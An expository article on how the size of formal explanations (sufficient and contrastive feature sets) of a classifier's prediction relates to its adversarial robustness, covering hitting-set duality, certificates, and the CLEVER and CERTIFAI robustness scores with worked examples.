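# Explanation size as a measure of the robustness of neural network predictions

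## What do robustness and explanation mean for a single prediction?

The explanation size of a machine-learning model's prediction is, depending on the author, the number of parts of the input that are enough to determine the prediction, or the number that would have to change to overturn it. Both counts concern how changes to the input affect the prediction, so researchers have used them to measure robustness, which is how well a prediction withstands such changes. The idea draws on two bodies of work that developed mostly separately. One began with the discovery, around 2014 for deep neural networks, that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make a network label it as something else. The other, formal explainability, uses logic to work out which parts of an input a prediction depends on.

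### Classifiers and distances

A classifier is a function that assigns every possible input a class from a fixed list. Examples include a neural network that reads handwritten digits and a bank's model that sorts loan applications into "accept" and "reject". The input consists of features, which are units that can be fixed or changed separately, such as pixels in an image, columns in a table or words in a sentence. The input under study is $v = (v_1, \dots, v_m)$, with $m$ features, the classifier is $\kappa$, and its prediction is $c = \kappa(v)$. The definitions below concern a single input $v$, because the same classifier can be robust at one input and fragile at another.

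Calling a change "small" requires a measure of distance between the two inputs, usually a norm of their difference. The L0 distance is the number of features that differ (it is commonly called a norm, though strictly it is not one). The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any one feature.

These distances can disagree about which of two altered images is farther from the original. Suppose an image has two pixels, both with brightness 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving the first to 0.8 and the second to 0.1 gives changes of 0.3 and 0.4, so the L0 distance is 2, the L2 distance is $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$ and the L∞ distance is 0.4. Changing only the second pixel, to 1, gives an L0 distance of 1 and L2 and L∞ distances of 0.5. The two altered images are equally far from the original in L2, but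 the first is farther in L0 and the second is farther in L∞. A robustness figure therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which norm was used.

### Attacks and certificates

Fix a norm and a perturbation bound $\varepsilon$, the largest change under consideration. An adversarial example is an input $x$ within that bound that receives a different prediction:

$$\|x - v\| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \kappa(x) \ne c.$$

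If no such $x$ exists, the input $v$ is $\varepsilon$-robust. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives essentially this definition. It does not require $c$ to be the correct class, so an image of a cat can be $\varepsilon$-robust even if the network classifies it as a dog.

The robust radius of $v$ is the distance from $v$ to the nearest input with a different prediction. It is the natural measure of robustness at a point, but it is hard to compute. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) attributes the difficulty to neural networks being neither convex nor smooth, and describes exact verification as generally intractable. In practice, people bound the radius from above and below.

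An attack, which is a search for an adversarial example, can give an upper bound on the radius. If it finds an example at distance 0.08, the radius is at most 0.08. If it finds nothing, the radius may be large, or the search may have been poor. A robustness certificate gives a lower bound. It is a proof that no change within a stated bound alters the prediction, so a certificate for 0.03 shows that the radius is at least 0.03. The program that looks for such proofs is called a verifier. For a given region, it proves that no adversarial example exists, finds one, or stops without an answer. Together, the attack and the certificate in this example show only that the radius lies between 0.03 and 0.08.

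Some published scores resemble lower bounds but are not certificates. The CLEVER score, for example, is a distance calculated from a sampled estimate of how steeply the network's output can change around an input. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) compared the score with the distances that two attacks reached on large image classifiers. For two of the networks, the score was smaller than the attack distances on more than 96% of the tested images, as a lower bound should be. On a few of the remaining images, it was larger than the distance to a known adversarial example, so it was not a valid bound. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports that CLEVER is close to the true minimum distance where an exact verifier, Reluplex, can compute it, but notes that CLEVER does not guarantee a lower bound. The paper also mentions that an early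 bound, calculated using the product of the norms of the network's weight matrices, is guaranteed but usually too loose to be useful.

### Sufficient sets and contrastive sets

Explanations of the formal kind are sets of features. A set $S$ is sufficient if holding its features at their present values keeps the prediction fixed, whatever the other features do:

$$\forall x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c.$$

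A set $Y$ is contrastive if changing only features in $Y$, with the rest at their present values, can alter the prediction:

$$\exists x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} x_i = v_i\Big) \wedge \kappa(x) \ne c.$$

The first definition uses "for all" and the second "there exists", and much of what follows in the field comes from that difference. One altered input is enough to show that a set is contrastive, but showing that a set is sufficient requires proving that no combination of values the free features could take changes the prediction.

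Marques-Silva (2022), *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a toy classifier that decides whether an animal is a dolphin by applying rules in order. It answers no if the animal has gills; otherwise yes if it has many teeth; otherwise no if its length is 4; and otherwise yes. For an animal with no gills, few teeth, a beak and length 5, the answer is yes. Gills and length together form a sufficient set, because any animal with no gills and length 5 gets the same answer whatever its teeth and beak. Gills alone form a contrastive set, and so does length alone, since changing either can turn the answer to no. Marques-Silva describes sufficient sets as answers to "Why?" and contrastive sets as answers to "Why not?"

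The set of all features is always sufficient, and adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. The same is true of contrastive sets, if any exist. Large sets are therefore uninformative, so the aim is to find small ones. A set can be small in two senses. A sufficient or contrastive set is subset-minimal if removing any one feature makes it lose that property, and minimum if no set with fewer features has the property. Every minimum set is subset-minimal, but the converse often fails. A subset-minimal sufficient set is called an abductive explanation (AXp), and a subset-minimal contrastive set is called a contrastive explanation (CXp).

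### A worked example

Suppose a classifier takes five yes/no features with weights 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1. It adds the weights of the features that are present and outputs yes when the total is at least 4. In the input under study, all five features are present, so the total is 8 and the output is yes.

The weights in a sufficient set must add up to at least 4, because in the worst case all the other features are absent. Features 1 and 2 together weigh 5. Removing feature 2 leaves a weight of 3, and removing feature 1 leaves a weight of 2, so {1,2} is subset-minimal. Feature 1 and any one of the light features together weigh exactly 4. Without feature 1, a sufficient set needs feature 2 and two of the light features. The subset-minimal sufficient sets are therefore {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4}, {1,5}, {2,3,4}, {2,3,5} and {2,4,5}. The minimum size is two, but {2,3,4} is also a subset-minimal explanation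 and has three features.

A contrastive set must weigh at least 5, because removing it must bring the total below 4. The subset-minimal sets are {1,2}, {1,3,4}, {1,3,5}, {1,4,5} and {2,3,4,5}. The smallest again has two features, and the largest has four. The nearest input with the answer no lacks features 1 and 2, so the robust radius in L0 is 2. The set {1,2} appears on both lists because keeping those two features is enough to preserve the answer and removing them is enough to change it.

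### Explanations within a bound

The definitions so far let the free features take any value. This is a severe demand for images, because the prediction must hold even when everything outside the set is replaced with noise. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore add the condition $\|x - v\| \le \varepsilon$ to both formulas. A set is then sufficient within $\varepsilon$ if holding it fixed rules out every adversarial example within that distance. It is contrastive within $\varepsilon$ if some adversarial example within that distance changes only features in the set. They call the results distance-restricted explanations. Other authors call such a sufficient set a verified explanation once they have proved that it holds against every permitted change.

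In the five-feature example, with L0 as the distance, $\varepsilon$ is simply the number of features that may change at once:

| Features that may change | Subset-minimal contrastive sets | Subset-minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | the empty set |
| 2 | {1,2} | {1}, {2} |
| 3 | {1,2}, {1,3,4}, {1,3,5}, {1,4,5} | {1}, {2,3,4}, {2,3,5}, {2,4,5} |
| 4 or 5 | all five listed above | all seven listed above |

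If only one feature may change, the answer cannot flip, so no feature needs to be held fixed. If two may change, holding either feature 1 or feature 2 fixed is enough to prevent a flip. So the same prediction of the same classifier has a minimum sufficient set of size zero, one or two, depending on $\varepsilon$.

With real-valued features, the bound can matter even more. One classifier in Huang and Marques-Silva has three such features and predicts class 1 when $x_1$ lies strictly between 0 and 2 and $4x_1 \ge x_2 + x_3$. At the input (1,1,1), with no bound, one has to hold all three features fixed, because a large enough $x_2$ or $x_3$ breaks the inequality. If the changes may add up to at most 1, holding $x_1$ fixed is enough, because $4x_1$ stays at 4 and $x_2 + x_3$ can reach at most 3.

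Under the L∞ norm, the smallest contrastive set can shrink as the bound grows. Huang and Marques-Silva describe a two-feature case in which both features have to change together to flip the prediction at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, but either one is enough at $\varepsilon = 1$. This cannot happen under L0, because a larger bound only adds sets with more features.

### Where the ideas came from

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) introduced the sufficient-set explanation to machine learning in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*. They converted probabilistic classifiers with discrete features into decision diagrams and used these to find prime-implicant explanations, named after the term in logic for a set of conditions that guarantees an outcome and from which none can be dropped. They called the number of features in such an explanation its length. In their introduction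 they seek the "smallest subset" of features that makes the rest irrelevant, but their formal definition requires only that no feature can be dropped (subset-minimality), so one classification can have explanations of different lengths. In their case study, a classifier predicts the party of a member of the US Congress from 16 votes. One Republican's classification had 30 explanations, only two of which had the shortest length, nine votes. Across all the classifier's decisions, the lengths ranged from nine to thirteen.

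Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, extended the idea to any model that can be written as logical constraints, including neural networks. The name comes from abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it. They preferred explanations with fewer features because people find short explanations easier to understand, not because of robustness. They wanted minimum explanations where possible but treated subset-minimal ones as the more practical goal, since finding a minimum one can take vastly more computation.

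Contrastive sets also have origins in law and philosophy. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people turned down by an automated system a useful explanation of this form: the bank refused the loan because your income was £30,000, and at £45,000 it would have granted it. Here a counterfactual is a specific nearby input that receives a different prediction. It carries more information than a contrastive set, which would name income but not the £45,000. Ideally, a counterfactual changes the original input as little as possible, and they noted that an adversarial perturbation of an image is "a counterfactual by a different name", given the right distance function. They added that most attacks spread small changes over many features, whereas one or two changes are more useful to a person deciding what to do about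 a loan. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, later defined contrastive sets logically and proved that the subset-minimal contrastive sets determine the subset-minimal sets of features that suffice for the prediction, and vice versa.

As a result, "explanation size" now refers to two quantities. One is the number of features in a sufficient set, which Shih and colleagues call length. The other is the size of a change that overturns the prediction, which may be a count of features or a distance in some other norm. The first can grow while the second shrinks. If the threshold in the five-feature example rises from 4 to 8, so that the answer is yes only when every feature is present, the smallest sufficient set grows from two features to five and the smallest contrastive set shrinks from two to one. The prediction is then as fragile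 as it can be, because changing any one feature overturns it.

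## How can the size of an explanation say anything about robustness?

One equivalence ties sufficient sets to contrastive sets. Suppose that holding the features in $S$ fixed fails to guarantee the prediction. Then some input agrees with $v$ on $S$ but receives a different class, so changing only the features outside $S$ can alter the prediction. The features outside $S$ therefore form a contrastive set. The argument also runs backwards. With $F$ for the set of all features,

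$$S \text{ is sufficient} \iff F \setminus S \text{ is not contrastive}.$$

The size of the smallest contrastive set is the minimum number of features one must change to get a different prediction, which is the robust radius in L0. In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) explain that the features an adversarial example changes form a contrastive set, and that a contrastive set of $k$ features yields an adversarial example at an L0 distance of at most $k$.

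### Hitting sets

A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one element from each of them. It is minimal if removing any of its elements would make it miss at least one of those sets. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the subset-minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the subset-minimal contrastive sets, and that the same holds with the two kinds of set exchanged.

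1. A sufficient set hits every contrastive set. If $S$ had no feature in common with a contrastive set $Y$, all of $Y$ would lie outside $S$. Enlarging a contrastive set keeps it contrastive, so $F \setminus S$ would be contrastive and $S$ would not be sufficient.
2. A set that hits every contrastive set is sufficient. If $S$ were not sufficient, $F \setminus S$ would be a contrastive set, and $S$ plainly does not hit it.
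3. The sufficient sets are therefore the hitting sets of the contrastive sets. Every contrastive set contains a subset-minimal one, so it is enough to hit those. A sufficient set that can spare no feature is then the same thing as a minimal hitting set.

Exchanging the words "sufficient" and "contrastive" throughout proves the other half.

We can check this on the five-feature classifier from the previous section. Its subset-minimal contrastive sets are {1,2}, {1,3,4}, {1,3,5}, {1,4,5} and {2,3,4,5}. A hitting set that contains feature 1 hits the first four and needs one more feature to hit the last, which gives {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} and {1,5}. A hitting set without feature 1 needs feature 2 to hit {1,2} and two of features 3, 4 and 5 to hit the next three sets, which gives {2,3,4}, {2,3,5} and {2,4,5}. These are the same seven sufficient sets that we found by adding up the weights.

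Ignatiev and colleagues took the theorem from Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faulty machines. To translate it, Marques-Silva treats each feature as a component that "works" if it keeps its present value, and supposes that the machine outputs some class other than the prediction. A minimal set of components that cannot all be working, given that output, is an abductive explanation. A minimal set of components whose failure would account for the output is a contrastive explanation.

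The duality also implies that a feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one. An abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set, so each of its features is needed to hit some contrastive explanation and must therefore appear in it. In the dolphin example, the beak appears in neither kind of explanation.

Huang and Marques-Silva showed that the theorem still holds when perturbations are bounded. The bound only excludes some inputs, and the steps above work for whatever inputs remain. For example, if only two of the five features may change at once, the only contrastive set is {1,2}, and its minimal hitting sets are {1} and {2}.

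### A certificate is an explanation of size zero

Put the empty set into the definition of sufficiency within $\varepsilon$. Nothing stays fixed, and the definition becomes

$$\forall x:\ \|x - v\| \le \varepsilon \rightarrow \kappa(x) = \kappa(v),$$

which is the definition of $\varepsilon$-robustness. An input is therefore $\varepsilon$-robust exactly when the empty set is a verified explanation of its prediction, and a robustness certificate for $\varepsilon$ is a proof that an explanation of size zero exists. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, treat this as a special case of the duality. Without an adversarial example there is no contrastive set, and the empty set is the only minimal hitting set of a collection with nothing in it.

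Their 2023 paper gives the example of a two-feature classifier that outputs class 0 at the input (0,1) and switches to class 1 when the first feature rises above about 0.695. The explanation is empty when features can change by up to 0.5, and it is {1} when they can change by up to 0.7. The paper also lists the empty set as the contrastive explanation at 0.5, which must be a slip, since changing no features cannot change a prediction.

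Huang and Marques-Silva describe a verified explanation as an irreducible reason for the model to have no adversarial example within $\varepsilon$. When the explanation is not empty, its size measures how far the input is from having a certificate, by counting the features that an attacker must be prevented from changing before the rest of the input becomes $\varepsilon$-robust.

An explanation of size zero means that a prediction is robust only against the inputs that count as possible. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) explains sequences of decisions by a network that controls a system over time. In its toy system, the third of three inputs cannot change from one step to the next. Holding that input fixed at the first step guarantees both of the network's actions, so the second step adds no features to the explanation. Taken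 alone, the second action is not robust, because changing the third input flips it. The second step's explanation is empty because a rule about the system's surroundings keeps the third input constant, and the guarantee fails if that rule does not hold.

### Three bounds

Let $m$ be the number of features and $d$ the size of the smallest contrastive set, which is the L0 robust radius. If the classifier gives the same answer for every input, there is no contrastive set and so no $d$ to bound. Otherwise, three inequalities link $d$ to the sizes of explanations.

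Long explanations put a ceiling on the radius. Changing $d - 1$ features never flips the prediction, so any $m - d + 1$ features form a sufficient set if one holds them fixed. A subset-minimal sufficient set $X$ cannot be larger than that, because one could drop a feature and still have enough. Hence

$$d \le m - |X| + 1.$$

The congressional classifier of Shih and colleagues uses 16 votes, and its explanations contain nine to thirteen of them. By the bound, some change to at most eight votes will flip any given decision, and some change to at most four will flip any decision with a thirteen-vote explanation.

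For images, the upper bound is usually too high to be useful. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features. An explanation of 200 pixels shows only that some change to 585 pixels or fewer flips the prediction, and lowering that number to ten would take an explanation of 775 pixels. The bound is also guaranteed only if the explanation is subset-minimal. The set of all features, for example, implies nothing about the radius. In practice, as Huang and Marques-Silva point out, an algorithm that keeps a feature whenever its verifier runs out of time can return a set with unnecessary features.

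Several separate explanations put a floor under the radius. A contrastive set must take a feature from every sufficient set. If $t$ sufficient sets have no features in common, those are $t$ different features, so

$$d \ge t.$$

This is a robustness certificate for L0: no change to $t - 1$ features alters the prediction. In the five-feature classifier, the explanations {1,3} and {2,4,5} are disjoint, which proves that the radius is at least 2, its true value. A single explanation, however short, gives only $d \ge 1$, which holds for every input. Having several disjoint explanations protects the prediction, and we cannot tell how many there are from the size of any one of them.

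The same argument with the roles exchanged gives a minimum size for explanations. If no two of $k$ contrastive sets share a feature, every sufficient set must contain a different feature from each, so it has at least $k$ features. A prediction that can be overturned in more separate ways therefore needs larger explanations.

Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, use a sharper version of this last bound for neural networks. They first find the single features that can each flip the prediction, all of which every explanation must contain. They then look for pairs of the remaining features that can flip it together, and find the smallest set that includes at least one feature from each pair. The number of single features plus the size of this set is a lower bound on the size of the smallest explanation. If the bound is 5 and an algorithm has found an explanation of 7 features, that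 explanation is at most 7/5 the size of the smallest one. Bassan and Katz expected small contrastive sets, meaning small sets of features that can flip a prediction, to be common because some attacks fool image classifiers by altering one pixel. If 20 pixels can each flip a prediction, every explanation of it contains at least those 20 pixels.

Two explanations can sometimes determine the radius exactly, without a search for adversarial examples. Bassan and Katz illustrate their definitions with a toy network that has three yes/no inputs, all switched on. The third input alone is a subset-minimal sufficient set, and the first two together form another. The sets are disjoint, so the radius is at least 2. The larger set contains two of the three inputs, so the radius is at most $3 - 2 + 1 = 2$.

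### The same quantities in the theory of Boolean functions

Complexity theorists studied these sizes for functions of yes/no variables before anyone applied them to machine learning. They call a sufficient set a certificate, which is different from a robustness certificate. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) presents certificates as perhaps the simplest kind of explanation and defines the certificate complexity of a function at an input as the size of the smallest certificate for that input. It describes smaller certificates as preferable because they explain the function's output on more inputs.

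*A Tight Lower Bound on Certificate Complexity in Terms of Block Sensitivity* (2014) defines block sensitivity at an input as the largest number of disjoint groups of variables such that flipping all the variables in any one group changes the output. For yes/no features, this equals the largest number of disjoint contrastive sets, so the bound on explanation length means that certificate complexity is at least block sensitivity.

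Counting disjoint sets can waste information when contrastive sets overlap. In the five-feature classifier, every two of them do, so the count gives a minimum length of one, although the shortest explanation has two features. *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2018) defines a refinement that gives each contrastive set $Y$ a weight $w_Y$ instead of counting it or leaving it out. The total weight of the sets that contain any one feature may not exceed 1. For any sufficient set $S$,

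$$\sum_Y w_Y \;\le\; \sum_Y w_Y\,|S \cap Y| \;=\; \sum_{i \in S}\ \sum_{Y \ni i} w_Y \;\le\; |S|,$$

where the first step uses the fact that $S$ hits every $Y$. Give {1,2} a weight of 0.4, {2,3,4,5} a weight of 0.6, and the other three sets 0.2 each. Every feature then carries exactly 1, and the total is 1.6. A set cannot have 1.6 features, so every explanation has at least two, which is the right answer.

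*On the resolution of the sensitivity conjecture* (2019) offers a geometric picture. The possible inputs are the corners of an $m$-dimensional cube, coloured according to the classifier's output. Fixing some features of the input $v$ and freeing the rest gives a smaller cube that contains $v$, and the fixed features are sufficient if all its corners have one colour. The smallest explanation therefore corresponds to the largest one-colour cube around $v$. L0 robustness instead concerns the ball of all corners within a given number of steps of $v$. A one-colour ball of radius $r$ contains every $r$-dimensional cube through $v$, so robustness limits how long explanations can be. A large one-colour cube does not guarantee even a one-colour ball of radius 1, because a single step in the direction of a fixed feature can lead to the other colour.

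### Four rules with 101 features

Four simple classifiers show how far apart the two sizes can be. The input has 101 yes/no features, all equal to 1, and each classifier outputs 1 for it. AND requires every feature to be 1, OR requires at least one, majority requires at least 51, and the last classifier copies the first feature and ignores the others.

| Rule | Smallest sufficient set | Smallest contrastive set (L0 radius) | Ceiling on the radius from the sufficient set's size | Floor from disjoint sufficient sets |
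|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| Majority | 51 | 51 | 51 | 1 |
| Copy feature 1 | 1 | 1 | 101 | 1 |

AND, majority and OR belong to a family of rules that output 1 if at least $k$ features are 1. The smallest sufficient set has $k$ features, and the smallest contrastive set has $102 - k$. Each feature removed from the smallest sufficient set therefore increases the radius by one, so explanation size measures robustness within this family, though not necessarily for other rules.

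The copying rule does not fit this pattern, because changing one feature changes its prediction even though its explanation is as short as OR's and covers half of all $2^{101}$ possible inputs. Robustness can also differ between inputs to the same classifier when explanation size does not. If only one of the 101 features is 1, OR still outputs 1 and has an explanation of size one, but its radius falls from 101 to 1.

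The majority function shows how weak this lower bound can be. Any two sets of 51 features out of 101 overlap, so disjoint explanations certify no robustness here, even though changing any 50 features leaves the prediction the same. Weights also do little to improve the bound on the minimum length of an explanation. The best total weight for majority is 101/51, or about 1.98, which gives a refined bound of 2, while the true minimum is 51.

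More generally, let $s$ be the size of the smallest sufficient set. The ceiling gives $s + d \le m + 1$. Conversely, any positive whole numbers $s$ and $d$ that satisfy this inequality can occur together. A rule that reads only $s + d - 1$ of the features and outputs 1 if at least $s$ of them are 1 achieves this. For example, reading 14 features and requiring ten of them to be 1 gives a smallest explanation of ten features and a radius of five. The size of the smallest explanation therefore rules out every L0 radius above $m - s + 1$, but no positive radius up to that value. A large $s$ limits robustness, but a small $s$ is compatible with both high robustness and a prediction that a single change can flip.

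Learned models can also make fragile predictions that have short explanations. Marques-Silva analyses a decision tree for tic-tac-toe positions with five yes/no features. For one input, the tree tests all five features, but the two that record an x in the top-right and bottom-right squares are enough to guarantee its answer. These two form the only abductive explanation, so by the duality each is a contrastive set on its own. The actual radius is therefore one, although the ceiling from the explanation's size is four.

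### How the sizes depend on the perturbation bound

All three inequalities also hold within a bound $\varepsilon$, as long as the sufficient and contrastive sets use the same bound and norm. Then $d$ is the smallest number of features that must change in an adversarial example within $\varepsilon$. However, the size of the explanation also depends on $\varepsilon$.

Huang and Marques-Silva's three-feature classifier, with its condition $4x_1 \ge x_2 + x_3$, again serves as an example. Changes to the input (1,1,1) are measured here in the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all the features, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed. The smallest change that breaks the inequality lowers $x_1$ to just under 0.5, so the robust radius is 0.5. For $\varepsilon$ up to 0.5, the explanation is empty. For larger $\varepsilon$ up to 2, the explanation is {1}, because holding $x_1$ fixed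 is enough when $x_2 + x_3$ cannot exceed 4. Above 2, raising either $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone can break the inequality, so the explanation is {1,2,3}, the same as with no limit on the changes. The explanation therefore grows from zero features to one to three as $\varepsilon$ increases, although the classifier, the input and the robust radius stay the same.

Under the L∞ norm, the same classifier goes through more stages:

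| $\varepsilon$ (L∞) | Subset-minimal contrastive sets | Subset-minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/3 | none | the empty set |
| above 1/3, up to 0.4 | {1,2,3} | {1}, {2}, {3} |
| above 0.4, up to 0.5 | {1,2}, {1,3} | {1}, {2,3} |
| above 0.5, up to 1 | {1} | {1} |
| above 1, up to 2 | {1}, {2,3} | {1,2}, {1,3} |
| above 2 | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1,2,3} |

The minimum size of a sufficient set never falls as $\varepsilon$ grows, because a set that is sufficient within a large bound is also sufficient within any smaller one. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that a contrastive set, in turn, remains contrastive within any larger bound, though it may stop being subset-minimal. However, the size of a merely subset-minimal explanation can fall as $\varepsilon$ grows. For example, an algorithm might return {2,3} at $\varepsilon = 0.45$ but can return only {1} at $\varepsilon = 0.6$.

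As $\varepsilon$ grows, the minimum explanation size first rises above zero at the robust radius, which for this input is 0.5 in L1 and 1/3 in L∞. How much it rises after that depends on how many features can then take part in a flip. Measuring the size at a single $\varepsilon$ shows whether the radius in that norm is smaller than $\varepsilon$, but nothing more about the radius.

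## Can the distance to the nearest counterfactual serve as a robustness score?

A more direct way to measure a model's robustness is to take many inputs, search for the nearest input to each that gets a different prediction, and average the distances. This score measures how large a change must be to alter the prediction, not how many features must change.

### Adversarial frequency and severity

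Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, proposed two statistics that summarise the robust radius over many inputs. Let $\rho(x)$ be the radius at $x$ in the L∞ norm, and let $\varepsilon$ be a bound within which no adversarial example should exist. The adversarial frequency $\phi$ is the probability that a randomly drawn input has a radius of at most $\varepsilon$. The adversarial severity $\mu$ is the average radius of those inputs:

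$$\phi(\varepsilon) = \Pr[\rho(x) \le \varepsilon], \qquad \mu(\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}[\rho(x) \mid \rho(x) \le \varepsilon].$$

Despite the name, a lower severity is worse because the adversarial examples are closer. For four inputs with radii 2, 6, 30 and 50 and $\varepsilon = 20$, the frequency is 50% and the severity is 4. Changing the last radius from 50 to 500 would raise the mean radius from 22 to 134.5 but leave the frequency and severity unchanged.

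Calculating $\rho$ exactly is intractable, so Bastani and colleagues search only for the second most probable class, and only in the region around $x$ where every ReLU unit in the network stays on or off as it is at $x$. A ReLU unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so the network is linear within this region and a linear program can find the nearest input of that class there. The search misses any closer adversarial example that lies outside the region or belongs to a third class, so the distance it finds is an upper bound on $\rho$.

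Three searches for adversarial examples gave different results on the same LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with $\varepsilon$ set to 20 of the 255 brightness levels. A fast one-step attack found an adversarial example for one of 10,000 test images, or 0.01%. An older optimisation method found them for 1.32% of images, and the linear program for 7.15%. An image counts as robust whenever the search fails on it, so the weakest search made the network look most robust.

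A weak search can also reverse the ranking of two networks. Bastani and colleagues trained LeNet further on adversarial examples from the older method and, separately, on examples from their own linear-programming method. After two rounds, the network trained on the older method's examples was slightly better when measured with that method (0.99% against 1.12%). But it was clearly worse when measured with the linear program (6.97% against 5.03%), and hardly better than the original LeNet, because it had learned to resist the particular search that supplied its training examples.

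### How CLEVER estimates the distance

CLEVER approaches the radius from below, by asking how fast the network's output can change. Let $g(x)$ be the network's score for the predicted class minus its score for some other class. The prediction can switch to that class only once $g$ has fallen to zero. If $g$ falls by at most $L$ per unit of distance anywhere within $R$ of the input, then the switch requires a change of at least

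$$\min\left(\frac{g(x)}{L},\ R\right).$$

For example, if the margin is 2 and the steepest slope is 10, no change smaller than 0.2 can switch the prediction, provided that $R$ is at least 0.2. The bound is capped at $R$ because, as *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) explains, the slope estimate might not hold beyond $R$. The slope $L$ is the largest norm of the gradient of $g$ in the region. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) pairs an $L_p$ distance with an $L_q$ gradient norm, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$, so an L2 distance uses the L2 gradient norm and an L∞ distance uses the L1 norm.

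Checking the gradient at every point is impossible, so CLEVER checks a random sample. In the experiments of *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the algorithm drew 1,024 random points around the image, kept the largest gradient norm, and repeated this 500 times. It then fitted the 500 maxima with a reverse Weibull distribution, one of the three forms that extreme value theory allows for the maximum of many samples. This distribution has a finite upper end, and CLEVER uses its estimated value as $L$. One score for one image and one target class therefore takes 512,000 gradient calculations.

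*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Its counterexample is an ordinary, fragile network with an added first step that rounds each input value to one of 255 levels. The rounding hardly affects the predictions, but it makes the output flat between levels, with jumps from one level to the next, so the gradient is zero at almost every sampled point. CLEVER therefore gives the network a very high score, as if its output were constant. CLEVER is meant only for functions without such jumps, but Goodfellow shows that replacing them with very narrow ramps satisfies this condition and hides the slope almost as well.

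*On Extensions of CLEVER* replies that an evaluator who can see inside the network can calculate gradients as if the rounding left the image unchanged. The paper tests this on a large image classifier. The average score for the runner-up class was 0.102 when the classifier first reduced each colour channel to three bits and 0.142 when it did not, so the masking no longer inflated the score. This answers the staircase example for an evaluator who knows about the rounding. Goodfellow had already granted that such a user may get reasonable estimates. His remaining concern was numerical error, which can flatten gradients unintentionally, and CLEVER does not detect when that happens.

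### CERTIFAI

CLEVER needs gradients, and therefore access to the network's internals. Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), in *CERTIFAI*, proposed a score that needs only the model's predictions, and they described it as the first robustness score for black-box models. For an input $x$ and a model $f$, they look for the counterfactual $c$ that solves

$$\min_c\ d(x, c) \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(c) \ne f(x).$$

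They search with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by repeated selection and random variation:

1. Generate random points and keep those with a different prediction from $x$, or with a particular class if the user specifies one.
2. Give each candidate a fitness of $1/d(x,c)$, so that closer candidates are fitter, and select the fittest.
3. Mutate some of them by arbitrarily changing some feature values. The mutation probability is 0.2.
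4. Cross some of them over by exchanging feature values at random between candidates. The crossover probability is 0.5.
5. Discard candidates that no longer have the required prediction, recalculate the fitness of the rest, and return to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of generations, return the fittest candidate, $c^*$.

For images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each, Sharma and colleagues used 30,000 candidates and 1,000 generations. The resulting images looked almost identical to the originals, but the network classified them differently.

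The distance depends on the type of data. For tables, it is a weighted sum of a continuous part and a categorical part, with weights equal to the shares of continuous and categorical features. The continuous part adds up the absolute changes in the features, each divided by a measure of that feature's typical spread if training data are available. The categorical part is based on whether the values match. For images, the distance is $1/\text{SSIM}$, where SSIM is the structural similarity index, a measure of how alike two images look to people that is assumed to run from 0 to 1.

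The robustness score of a model, called the CERScore, is the mean distance over inputs:

$$\text{CERScore} = \mathbb{E}_x[d(x, c^*)].$$

A higher CERScore is supposed to mean a more robust model. To compare models trained on different data, Sharma and colleagues divide the score by the average distance between two data points of the same class. A normalised score of 0.1 means that the average distance from an input to its counterfactual is a tenth of the average distance between two points of the same class.

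### The test on three image classifiers

Sharma and colleagues calculated the score for three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They took 50 images from each of 100 classes and searched for counterfactuals in the second most likely class. They also calculated CLEVER scores for the same images.

| Network | CERScore | 95% interval | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1.17 | 1.09 to 1.25 | 0.229 |
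| ResNet-50 | 1.06 | 1.05 to 1.08 | 0.137 |
| MobileNet | 1.08 | 1.06 to 1.09 | 0.151 |

Both scores rank Inception-v3 first and ResNet-50 last, which Sharma and colleagues present as evidence that a black-box score can match one that uses gradients. But there are only six ways to rank three networks, so two unrelated scores would give the same ranking one time in six. The intervals for ResNet-50 and MobileNet also overlap. If the two sets of distances are independent, the difference of 0.02 is a little less than two standard errors. The test used the same images for both networks, so comparing them image by image might settle their order, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

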